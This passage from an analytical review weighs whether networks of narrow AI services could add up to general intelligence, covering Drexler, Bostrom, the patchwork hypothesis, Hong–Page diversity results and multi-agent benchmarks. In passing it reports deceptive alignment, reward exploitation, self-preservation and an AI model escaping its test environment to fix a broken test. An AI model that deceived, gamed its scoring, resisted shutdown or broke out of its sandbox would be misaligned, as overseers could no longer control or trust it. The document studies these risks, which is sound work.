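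Drexler accepts the standard argument that a system with an open-ended goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. But he thinks developers can avoid building systems with such goals, because high capability doesn't require them. He argues that evolution favoured organisms that preserved themselves, whereas developers select models for how well they do tasks, and a model's survival is not part of its training objective. This is a reason to doubt that self-preservation comes automatically with intelligence, but a model could still learn such behaviour from human writing, or from training on long tasks that it can't finish if someone stops it. Drexler lists deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, among the real risks, along with misuse and models that exploit flaws in how people score them. He regards these as problems for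 engineering and governance.

In the essay, Drexler assumes a good outcome and works backwards to what it would require. He is explicit that he isn't predicting what will happen. In the comments on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one reader complained about his record of long-term prediction, and another replied that people should read him to learn which technologies are possible, since he has almost stopped predicting when they will arrive. On that reading, he argues that people could build general capability out of bounded services, not that they will. In 2019 he had already singled out highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, such as money-maximisers, as a particularly difficult problem.

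## The case that a network of limited agents can itself be generally intelligent

Drexler describes a network that can do almost anything while no part of it pursues lasting aims. Other writers think such a network could itself be intelligent, much as people attribute abilities to a company as a whole. Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller minds whose overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system.

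### Bostrom's planet of geniuses

A collective gets stronger when it gains members, when its members improve or when it is better organised. Bostrom sets a high bar for collective superintelligence, which neither increasing the world's population by half nor finding a better way to run scientific conferences would meet. For the same reason, AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* calls companies superintelligent "only in a limited sense".

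Bostrom's example of a collective superintelligence is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with Earth's technology and a million times its population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's calibre, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom calls this collective loosely integrated because its people communicate no better than people on Earth do. He thinks that if they kept finding better ways to share information and work together on hard problems, they could eventually merge into a single mind of higher quality than any human one.

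The degree of integration matters because a loose collective does well when people can split a job, work on the parts at the same time and check each part separately, as engineers do with a spacecraft, but badly when the parts depend on one another too closely to be checked alone. Bostrom doubts that an office full of hack writers could produce the equivalent of *In Search of Lost Time*. The filter assistant's forty designs suit a loose collective because the checker can review each one separately. Choosing the coating, pressure and cleaning schedule for one filter is harder to share out because each choice affects the others.

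Even on suitable problems, adding more people may help less than MegaEarth suggests. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed the way science is organised, since scientists can read only so many papers however many their colleagues write. A graphene researcher replied that the easy discoveries had already been made, and that each experiment in the field was much harder than the last. MegaEarth would face both problems, and better organisation would solve only the first.

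The post also argues that one very fast mind should be able to do anything a comparable collective can, without the communication overhead. People in a group have different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

MegaEarth's inhabitants are all people, who are already generally intelligent. Bostrom's argument is therefore about how general minds might add up to a superintelligence. Whether limited minds can add up to a general one is a separate question.

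### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues published their patchwork hypothesis in December 2025 and have since revised it. Their argument starts with weaker agents, none of which is general alone. They expect these agents to have different strengths, partly because of scaffolding, the program around a model that gives it tools and a procedure to follow. Developers usually tune scaffolding to one field, which can make the agent worse at others, so two agents built on the same model may be good at different things.

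An agent in such a network passes each task to whichever agent has the most skill or the right tools. If none is good enough, the agents break the task up, restate it or work on it together. Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to lead companies to send tasks to specialists too, because the strongest model is too expensive for most jobs and a cheaper specialist is often good enough.

The agents also need a common way to connect. The paper's examples are the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024 for linking models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, a similar standard for messages between agents. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may contribute as much to general capability as better agents do. If connecting an agent stays expensive, few companies will do it and the network will stay sparse. If the cost falls almost to zero, they expect the network to grow very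 quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can build safeguards.

Making it easier for AIs to work together lets a network use skills its members already have, but it can't supply a skill that no member has. In Armstrong's toy example, two AIs that shared their abilities perfectly still scored 5 out of 100 for science, because neither had scored higher alone. Lower friction therefore lets a network do everything its members can do sooner. To become general, the network also needs either members whose skills already cover nearly everything, or combinations of skills that achieve things no single skill could.

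Fifty services can form 117,600 different chains of three (50 × 49 × 48) and more than five million chains of four. Most would be useless, so something has to pick out the few that suit an unfamiliar request. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might not need an orchestrator if agents could look one another up in directories or buy skills in a market. Each agent would then have to work out which skills it lacked and which agents had them, so the job of choosing would be spread across the network but would be no easier.

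The hypothesis also requires the network to become general before any single model does. Tomašev and colleagues argued that individual agents were still far from general, partly because most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. As of late 2026, the leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If single models keep improving this quickly, one of them may become general first.

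### What the financial report shows

In the financial-report example, Tomašev and colleagues credit the group with an ability that none of its four agents has. But the agents fall short mostly because they lack tools. The agent that searches for filings can't calculate a trend because it has no way to run code, and the one that runs code can't find the filings because it has no search engine. If all four run on the same model, a developer could give one agent the search engine, the document parser and the code interpreter, and it could write the report alone. The group can do something its members can't, but mainly because the developer divided the tools among them.

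The example would be stronger if the filings were too long for any one agent's context. The group could then divide them up and finish a job that no member could finish alone, whatever tools it had. That would still be division of labour, since the group would be doing more of the same kind of work as its members.

The same four agents might do surprisingly well on other requests, such as choosing a site for a clinic, which also involves finding documents, extracting figures and running calculations. But this breadth would come from general-purpose tools and a language model that can interpret almost any request, and a single agent with all the tools might be just as versatile. The paper's requirement that a patchwork AGI solve problems no single member can is therefore too easy to meet if the designer deliberately splits up the tools.

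### Groups whose members are already general

Genewein and colleagues consider a later stage than the patchwork hypothesis does, the path from AGI to superintelligence. In their account, every agent in the group already matches a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Such agents might form something like a fully automated company whose aims differ from those of its members. An AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. Researchers have begun to model how the speed of such groups trades off against their total cost.

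Their remarks on present-day groups are less encouraging for the patchwork hypothesis. They write that specialisation in AI collectives is "often superficial", because it usually consists of giving one general model different instructions, so the gains tend to come from doing many things at once. They leave open whether a group of identical models can gain more than this. They also describe how real specialisation could lead to more specialisation, as it has among people. Einstein could work on relativity because other people grew his food, and the resources that specialists save can support more specialists.

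Genewein and colleagues also consider the possibility that training on human writing limits each AI to human concepts. They think a large enough group of such AIs might still become superintelligent. But they doubt that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, and a million copies of it would lack the same concepts. The copies would have to discover those concepts by experiment, as people did, so the group's advantage would be its speed and size.

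### An archipelago of experts

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, thinks a collection of specialists could count as generally intelligent even if they were barely connected. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) hold that intelligence means doing "more with less", as physicists do when they use one inverse square law for gravity, electric force and sound. Krakauer and colleagues contrast such reasoning with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators". Kilov replies that most human expertise is such an assemblage.

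His evidence includes a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak. Participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. The experimenters then asked them how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version, only 3 of 15 participants found the answer. In another, the experimenters told participants to use the story as a hint, and all of them found it.

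Experts can be just as inflexible. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, and strong bridge players adapt less easily than weak ones to arbitrary rule changes. Kilov concludes that experts look flexible because they have learned a huge number of specific patterns. He argues that anyone who calls this intelligence should say the same of an AI system with millions of specialised modules, which he compares to an archipelago where each island is supreme in its own field. He accepts that people sometimes apply a principle from one field in another, such as the inverse square law.

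The studies are good evidence that expertise transfers poorly, but people can also do things outside their expertise. A radiologist who is only average at finding Waldo can still play the game, and can learn bridge from a friend. General intelligence includes competence at tasks the system wasn't built for, so a fixed set of specialised services would fall short of it, however many services it included. The network would need a way to make new services, which is the job of Drexler's service-builder.

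The tumour experiment is in one respect more encouraging for networks than Kilov suggests, because the participants already had the idea they needed and used it once someone pointed it out. A component that detected resemblances between problems could give specialists the same kind of hint, as the filter assistant's transfer service should. But Kilov also argues that detecting them requires knowledge of the particular subject. A transfer service would therefore need some knowledge of many fields, which would make it one of the least specialised parts of the network.

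### Different solvers or the best ones

The weakness of individual members may not matter if they are weak in different ways. Hong and Page explored this idea in a 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated a search for the best of 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver is one of the 1,320 possible ordered lists of three different numbers from 1 to 12. The solver (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead and moves there if its value is higher, then does the same with four steps and eleven, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Solvers in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher value.

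In a typical run, the ten best solvers averaged 87.1 alone, and ten random ones averaged 85.6. Working as groups, the best solvers averaged 92.56 over 50 trials, and the random ones averaged 94.53. The best solvers were similar to one another, so they got stuck in the same places. When Hong and Page allowed numbers up to 20, the random group's lead grew from about 2.0 points to 2.6. When they doubled the groups to twenty solvers, the lead shrank to 0.9.

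They also proved a theorem under stricter conditions. Every solver ranks solutions in the same way and never accepts a worse one. No solver always finds the best solution, but for every other solution some solver in the population can improve it. One solver is better on average than all the rest. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets the conditions. The last three columns show where each solver ends up from each starting point:

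| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

Solver 1 is the best, averaging 0.75 over the four starting points, while the others average 0.69. Two copies of solver 1 still average 0.75, because both get stuck at B. Solvers 2 and 3 together average 0.81, so the two weaker solvers beat two copies of the best. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach D. Solvers 1 and 3 also differ, but together they do no better than solver 1 alone, because adding a different solver helps only if it can make progress where the others can't.

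Page later wrote that the claim that diversity beats ability was true in the way that 1 + 1 = 2 is true. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found that the theorem was false as stated, because the proof requires that no two solutions have the same value. With that condition added, she called it trivial. Suppose there are six solvers. A group picked by throwing a die fifty times will almost certainly include all six. If someone instead throws the die 10,000 times and keeps the fifty best results, the group will almost certainly be fifty copies of the top solver. The random group wins because it includes the top solver as well as the other five.

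Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, defended the simulation but not the broad lessons drawn from it. In their replication, the random group won 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They pointed out that the values were random, so the best solvers on one circle had been lucky and would probably do no better than others on the next. When they gave neighbouring points similar values, skill carried over between problems, and groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups. A 2022 replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that the models can't reliably show when diversity wins. According to the research review in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, ability tends to matter more on hard technical or mathematical problems.

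One of Thompson's objections to Hong and Page's theorem has less force for AI. She noted that the theorem depends on exact copies, and that ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall. Developers can copy a model exactly, and ten copies with the same instructions may well duplicate each other's work, although some randomness in their output makes them differ slightly. The theorem therefore gives a reason not to fill a network with copies of its strongest model.

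Their result is much weaker support for general intelligence in a network. Every solver works on the same problem and can immediately recognise a better answer, which few components in the filter assistant could do. The theorem also assumes that whenever the other solvers get stuck, some solver in the population can make progress. A patchwork would need such a member for nearly every kind of task, and whether it would have one is the question in dispute.

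### Firms, markets and the people in them

Tomašev and colleagues compare their network to companies, research institutes and financial markets. An institute can solve problems that no single scholar could, and market prices combine information that no single trader has. The main objection is that all of these consist of people, who are already generally intelligent. A clerk who processes invoices can notice that one looks fraudulent, stand in for the receptionist or learn a new system in a week. Companies rely on such abilities whenever something unplanned happens, so their success doesn't show that a network of narrow services can be generally intelligent.

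A defender can answer that most of a worker's general ability goes unused. For example, a market needs a trader's bids but not their knowledge of cooking. This is fair for routine work, but trade unions have long been able to disrupt companies by "working to rule", or doing only what the rules require. Companies evidently depend on staff using judgment beyond their job descriptions. Bostrom mentions ants as a collective without such members. They live in large, orderly societies but have never developed complex language or abstract reasoning.

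Tomašev and colleagues also argue that AI agents should coordinate better than employees, because they can exchange information very quickly and because copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims. Better coordination may make a network faster and cheaper than a company, but it doesn't explain where general ability would come from.

The more persuasive reply is that current AI agents resemble the clerk more than the ant, because most run on a general language model with narrow instructions. That makes the comparison with companies a good one, but it also means that each agent has a good deal of general ability. This reduces the patchwork hypothesis to the claim that each agent has gaps that others can fill.

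Whether a network can cover its agents' gaps depends on whether the agents fail on different tasks. Suppose two agents each fail on 20% of tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail on only 4%, and a network that always chose the right agent would succeed on 96%. If they run on the same model and fail on the same tasks, the second agent adds nothing. Agents from different developers may share fewer gaps, but the network still needs a way to tell which one has the right answer.

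## The case that services are either too weak to matter or already general

Drexler's model depends on services that are bounded but together strong enough to do almost anything, and his critics doubt that services can be both. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) described a trade-off. More powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

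The filter assistant's checker illustrates both problems. If it only recomputes flow rates, it raises no safety concerns, but the orchestrator still has to judge everything else about a design. If it can find the flaw in any design from any field, it has to understand chemistry, engineering, regulations and the ways designers fool themselves. It would then be hard to call limited, and its developers would face much the same safety questions as the developers of a general agent.

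Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times and accepted much of it. He expected services to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For example, an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers without understanding law as lawyers do. His objections mainly concerned the later period, when services would compete with unified systems that can do nearly everything.

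### Why small services might not add up

Ngo argues that many complex tasks don't divide into separate parts. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them, which drew on conversations, essays and background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write the comments, because it isn't clear what the first would pass to the second.

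Ngo accepts that an advanced AI may have modules inside it. He objects to requiring that people choose what each module does or be able to read what passes between modules. Training often finds better internal divisions than people do, because people don't know what the best ones are. But Drexler's model needs each service to perform a known task. Without that requirement, Ngo points out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other general agent.

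Rohin Shah draws a similar lesson from the history of machine learning. In end-to-end training, developers train one system on the whole job, from raw input to final result, and the system learns the steps in between. Older image-recognition programs used hand-designed rules to pick out edges and textures, and a separate program then named the object. End-to-end training adjusts every stage according to whether the final name was right, so the system can learn features nobody would have thought to specify. Shah noted that this approach had won in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be winning in robotics. He expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he thought a single system would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

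In the filter assistant, the retrieval service returns up to twenty passages of text. If developers trained the whole assistant on whether its filters worked, the retrieval service might learn to send the searchers something more useful than text, perhaps lists of numbers that no person could read. But every training example would need a finished filter and a laboratory test. End-to-end training is strongest where examples are plentiful and results come quickly, and many valuable jobs have neither. Drexler answers that developers can train each service end to end and still choose how to connect the services. This works best when each service has its own quick test.

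Ngo also observes that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If separate services for leases, insurance letters and complaints all need to read closely and reason about motives, training those abilities into each one is wasteful. In Drexler's network, close reading could be a service that the others call, but it would then be one of the broadest in the network. Ngo expects developers to merge such services and to want the merged service to learn new tasks as quickly as people do. He thinks a service that could do this would be the kind of AGI that safety researchers already worry about.

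Tasks that no single service covers also need an overseer to combine the services. Ngo argues that this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning ability and perhaps no fixed time limit, because it would have to carry out and monitor long plans. Shah replied that a service can have broad understanding, giving translation as an example, and that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. They agreed that their dispute depended on whether the overseer's work can be divided up.

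### Soares's dilemma

In July 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI put the objection more sharply. He expects that in any attempt to split an AI into separate services, either the services will "fail to capture the heart of intelligence" and be irrelevant, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to raise the whole problem of controlling an AGI. Soares was answering an imagined version of Drexler, and he warned readers that he had probably simplified the real one.

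His confidence comes from another prediction, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He expects an AI to become capable in many fields suddenly, without the good behaviour it learned earlier carrying over. If general ability arrives in one jump, few services will be useful without already being general, but if it grows gradually, there could be many useful levels in between. Language models became more general with each generation, and people found them useful long before they could do most jobs. This counts against the idea that a service must be fully general to matter, though it doesn't rule out a later jump.

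Drexler has more recently argued that we need not choose between limiting what an AI can do and trusting its aims. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares a network of AIs to the organisations that sent spacecraft to the Moon, in which nobody understood everything and no single agent controlled the whole. He says that competitors and critics within such a network can make its results reliable even if some of its parts are not. Each component could then be as intelligent as its job requires.

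This is a serious answer to Soares's worry about control. But it no longer assumes that the services have limited abilities, so it can't show that a network of narrow services would be powerful. It also depends on the critics catching faults that the planners miss, which they may not do if both run on the same model.

### Systems that act and systems that advise

Another way to limit an AI is to have it give information or advice and leave the action to people. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent than these "tool AIs" and will beat them commercially.

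The commercial argument is that the person who approves each step eventually becomes the slowest part of the process. If that person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, improving the AI can at most double the system's speed. Gwern also cites chess played by teams of people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among its suggestions, and from around 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

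The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more when it can choose what to look at next. A searcher in the filter assistant that picks each test based on the last result will usually learn more from forty tests than one with a fixed list. Gwern adds that an agent can always match a tool by only giving advice, though he acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

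Gwern's argument counts mostly against requiring human approval at every step, and much less against bounded services. A search system that picks its own tests gets most of the benefit he describes, even with a fixed budget. His argument would undermine Drexler's model only if removing the budget and the stopping point kept improving results, as it might for an AI told to make money.

Language models gave each side some support. They acquired most of their knowledge without acting, so very capable systems don't have to begin as agents. But developers soon connected them to tools and trained them to carry out tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a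 broken test.

Businesses have also chosen to limit their AI agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people running 86 AI agents in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The developers had given up some capability to keep the systems reliable.

### How large a service should be

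Hanson replied to Ngo and Shah in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 post on Overcoming Bias. He calls a wide set of tasks a lump if one system can do them much more efficiently than several smaller systems could. He saw the dispute as being about how large these lumps would be, a question economists have long studied in companies.

A car maker can make its own seats or buy them. Economists expect a company to make things itself when they must fit closely with its central decisions, or when it is hard to write a contract for them. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with one monopolist, and the monopolists to merge into a few giants. Most scholars today don't expect this, even without regulation. Hanson asks why AI should be an exception, and adds that beginners have always underestimated how hard it is to build large software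 without internal structure.

The comparison with companies is useful but inconclusive. Economists would expect a company to keep work like Ngo's essay in-house, since no contract could specify the understanding that one service should deliver to another. But companies and AI models grow differently. A company entering a new line of business has to hire, pay and supervise people, whereas a model trained on general text picks up many skills together and can then be copied at very little cost.

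Neither Hanson nor his critics said much in 2019 about using a large model for a narrow task, but this became important once companies were selling general models.

### What general models did to specialisation

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, reassessed Drexler's report in 2023. He thought it gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Instead, they had begun to train foundation models, large models that learn from general material and then need only a little more training for a particular task.

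He illustrated the difference with invented figures. Automating any one task with its own model would cost $1 trillion, while a general model would cost $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task.

| Tasks automated | A new model for each task | One general model, then adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 1,000 | $1,000 trillion | $1.999 trillion |

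Both methods cost the same for the first task, but the general model is far cheaper for later ones. Barnett concluded that AI might quickly go from automating very little to automating almost everything. Even if no single agent took over, this would be one large lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted. Barnett also expected only a few companies to supply the best models, because training one costs so much.

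Barnett still saw a reason to specialise, because general models cost more to run. Once a developer has adapted a model to translation, it makes sense to shrink it as far as possible without making it translate worse. A model doing a chief executive's job might need to stay extremely general. On this account, developers start with a general model and save money by removing the abilities a task doesn't require. Most AI systems would also be built from a handful of base models, so a fault in one could spread to thousands of services.

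A reader objected that Drexler had forecast a modular world but GPT-4 was much more unified, since all its copies had the same training and nearly the same values. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 wasn't very modular but pointed out that people still used it as a bounded service.

### Specialists in name

Barnett's account fits current practice, except that many developers skip the extra training. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 70% relied on writing instructions for existing models instead of adjusting their weights. The researchers also studied 20 systems in depth, 17 of which used closed models, mostly the strongest available. The teams said running costs were trivial compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time the systems saved. Of the surveyed systems, 59% combined several models, but not always to gain specialist skills. Some sent simple work to a cheaper model, some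 paired a chemistry model with a general one, and at least one kept an old model running because a newer one broke its workflow.

Research systems often create specialists in the same way. *OFA-MAS* (2026) describes a method for designing teams of agents from a pool of 19 roles, including a doctor, a historian, a psychologist and a mathematician. The mathematician's instructions begin "You are a mathematician who is good at math games".

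*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that a single copy of a model can reproduce the work of any team of agents that share that model. The single copy keeps one running conversation and, at each step, switches to the instructions of whichever agent would have acted next. If it sees the same text, gets the same results from tools and uses the same settings, it produces the same transcripts with the same probabilities. It usually costs no more, because it doesn't have to process the shared text again for each agent. The proof is close to a restatement of the setup, but it shows that the team has no abilities beyond those of the model and its tools.

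*Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams of agents worked on hard mathematics problems with and without role descriptions, with the agents, budget and order of turns unchanged. Every agent put forward its own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, and in at least 84.6% without them. The roles therefore made the agents divide the work, but they did not improve the team's first answer.

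Experiments on teams of general models told to play specialists can't show what narrow services would do together, because telling a model to act as a historian doesn't remove its ability to do algebra. If a "historian", a "doctor" and a "mathematician" together answer a question about contract law, each of them might have answered correctly alone, so the result doesn't show that narrow parts have combined into something broader. If the team does no better than one model, that doesn't count against narrow services either, since parts with different abilities might have helped one another. A fair experiment would need components that fail outside their own jobs when tested alone.

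*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that neither mixing models nor adding randomness to their output removed the risk of agents becoming too alike. This strengthens Barnett's concern about common ancestry and weakens Drexler's hope that rival AIs will catch one another's mistakes.

### Narrow models against general ones

A few studies compare models that do differ in training. Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, came close to a test at equal cost. They compared a general model, Llama-3.1-8B, with physics and chemistry models that other developers had built from the same 8-billion-parameter base. The general model did better in every scientific field, especially physics and chemistry. Each specialist answered some questions that the general model got wrong, but these were spread fairly evenly across subjects, so they didn't reflect the specialist's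 supposed expertise.

This result seems to conflict with the Princeton group's medical models, which beat much larger general ones. The quality of the specialist training probably explains much of the difference, since models described as specialists can be trained well or badly. Both studies used specialists that started out as general models, so neither tested components that had always been narrow.

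Small models have a clearer advantage in repetitive work. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a new chip, gives the examples of sorting messages into a fixed set of labels and making a single tool call in a fixed format. It cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues (2025) that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls to large models in three open agent systems. The chip's designers have a commercial interest in cheap small models, but jobs like these plausibly need little general ability.

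The saving can disappear on harder work. *FormulaCode* (2026), which tests how well AI agents make large programs run faster, ranked models by performance adjusted for cost. The expensive models still came first, partly because weaker ones used more tokens on each job.

Narrowing a model's scaffolding, the program around it, sometimes cuts costs without changing the model. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) reports on a 27-billion-parameter model that completed the same software task under seven different scaffoldings, at costs that varied by a factor of 139. The general-purpose scaffoldings loaded instructions and tools for many kinds of work, whether or not the task needed them. The comparison covered only one task, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

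*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (August 2026) found that no model led in every category, but a router choosing between just two general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, did as well as one choosing from all the models compared. Picking the cheapest model that came within a point of the best saved only 5%. On Hanson's question, this suggests that the efficient lumps in 2026 were very large, at least for difficult work.

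*Skim* (2026), which describes a system that makes AI agents cheaper to run on websites, shows Ngo's overseer problem more directly. Smaller models were nearly as accurate as the strongest ones when given only the part of a web page that contained the answer. On full pages their accuracy fell sharply, while the strongest models could still handle them. Something therefore had to find the right part of the page before a small model could do the job. If that meant running one of the strongest models over the whole site, the cost would cancel the saving.

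## What recall, parallel exploration, error detection and transfer each add

A network whose components all run on the same general model can do better than that model alone if it supplies facts the model doesn't have, tries many answers and keeps the best, catches mistakes, or applies a method from another field. These functions have different requirements and stop helping at different points.

### Recall

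A retrieval service puts text into a model's context that the model could not have produced on its own, such as a paper published after its training ended. If a laboratory reported last month that a promising filter coating dissolves in chlorinated water, one retrieved passage can give the searchers a result they couldn't have reached by further reasoning.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proved a general version of this point. Suppose several agents working on a question all see some shared evidence, and each may also hold private evidence. If the combined private evidence would add nothing to the shared evidence, no exchange of messages can add information about the answer, however long the agents talk. The proof uses a basic result of information theory, that processing data can't create information the data lacked. The agents build their messages from the evidence, earlier messages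 and random choices, so their whole conversation only processes what they already had.

Pieces of information that are useless separately can determine an answer when combined. Suppose three agents each hold a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the answer is the exclusive-or of the three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any one or two of the agents have only an even chance of guessing the answer, because a missing bit is equally likely to flip it or leave it unchanged. All three together can work it out with certainty. A retrieval service that ranks passages by how useful each one is alone could therefore discard all three pieces of a complete answer.

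The theorem assumes a model that makes perfect use of the information in its context. Real models overlook things, so they can benefit from working further on the same evidence, including by exchanging messages. Mathematics problems contain everything needed to solve them, yet people still find them hard. The evidence is mixed on whether discussion is a good use of the extra computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate a set of hard multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They answered 56.7% correctly, using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 separate answers from the same model was correct on 58.1%, using 13,982 tokens. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that, with equal computation, debate beat voting by 1.3 percentage points and a design in which models combine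 one another's drafts beat voting by 2.7.

These differences are much smaller than the effect of missing evidence. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, the model had to pick the best of four candidates. Four criteria, which every agent saw, favoured the wrong candidate. Six others favoured the right one, but each of the five agents saw only two of those. A single copy of the model with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time, using 777 tokens. The five agents, debating with split evidence, chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and used thirty times as many tokens.

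The agents failed mainly because they didn't pass on what they knew. Only 6% of cases had every agent mentioning all its private criteria. Most agents began by naming the wrong candidate, and when the other four all named that candidate, an agent changed its mind only 4.4% of the time. The model is small, and stronger ones may share evidence better, although a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model got none of 50 cases right with split evidence and all 50 right with full evidence. For the filter assistant, this favours sending every relevant passage to one reader over giving each searcher a few passages and relying on them to share what they find.

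Something also has to call the retrieval service, and a model that doesn't detect that it lacks a fact may not do so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and measures how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. The rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, though by the same arithmetic Gemini 4 Carbon got only about 59% of all the questions right.

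So the model with the best factual recall may be bad at deciding when to look a fact up. An orchestrator that guesses this often would skip the retrieval service in many cases where it was needed, unless its developers required a search for every factual claim. The test measures only recall, so it doesn't show how much retrieval would raise either model's score.

The gain from recall is limited by what the collection contains and how well the model can use it. Passages about leases, for example, help only a model that can already draft a lease.

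### Parallel exploration

A model's attempts vary in quality, so if it runs many at once, the best of forty designs will usually be better than a typical one, even though the extra attempts add no new facts.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, give a formula for how much better. Suppose B agents are available and work in teams of k, which gives B/k separate attempts. Call the average score of one team μ, and the spread of its scores (their standard deviation) σ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score is about

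μ + σ √(2 ln(B/k))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is what a typical attempt achieves, and the second is what luck adds when someone can pick the best of several. Agents working alone get the most attempts, but each attempt has a low average. One team containing all B agents has only one attempt, and since the logarithm of 1 is 0, luck adds nothing.

Each extra attempt raises the expected best score by less than the one before. The formula overstates the gain when there are few attempts, but exact values are easy to calculate. On average, the best of 10 attempts is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Going from 100 attempts to 10 therefore lowers the expected best score by only about one standard deviation. If groups of ten agents beat a lone agent's average by more than that, and their scores vary as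 much as lone agents' scores do, then 100 agents can expect a better best score in ten groups than working alone.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks in nine fields. The tasks included speeding up code for graphics chips, locating a source of groundwater pollution, writing a proof that a computer can check, and exploiting a known flaw in a web browser. Every agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and had 12 hours, its own workspace and a scoring program it could call at any time. Team members shared a forum for posting and reading notes, and had no assigned roles or manager. Each task had about 100 solo runs and ten runs by teams of ten.

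With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 solo agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The teams' average lead was 27%, up from 10% with ten agents in total. The table shows six of the tasks, each scored on its own scale.

| Task | Average for one agent | Average for one team of ten | Lead of ten teams over 100 solo agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a checkable proof of a theorem | 3.5 | 23.2 | +188% |
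| Speeding up one piece of graphics-chip code | 7.27 | 13.12 | +40% |
| Classifying the nodes of a network | 52.1 | 79.0 | +17% |
| Exploiting a browser flaw | 3.75 | 5.40 | +17% |
| Placing advertisements | 62.0 | 74.3 | +1% |
| Speeding up a second piece of chip code | 0.724 | 1.334 | −8% |

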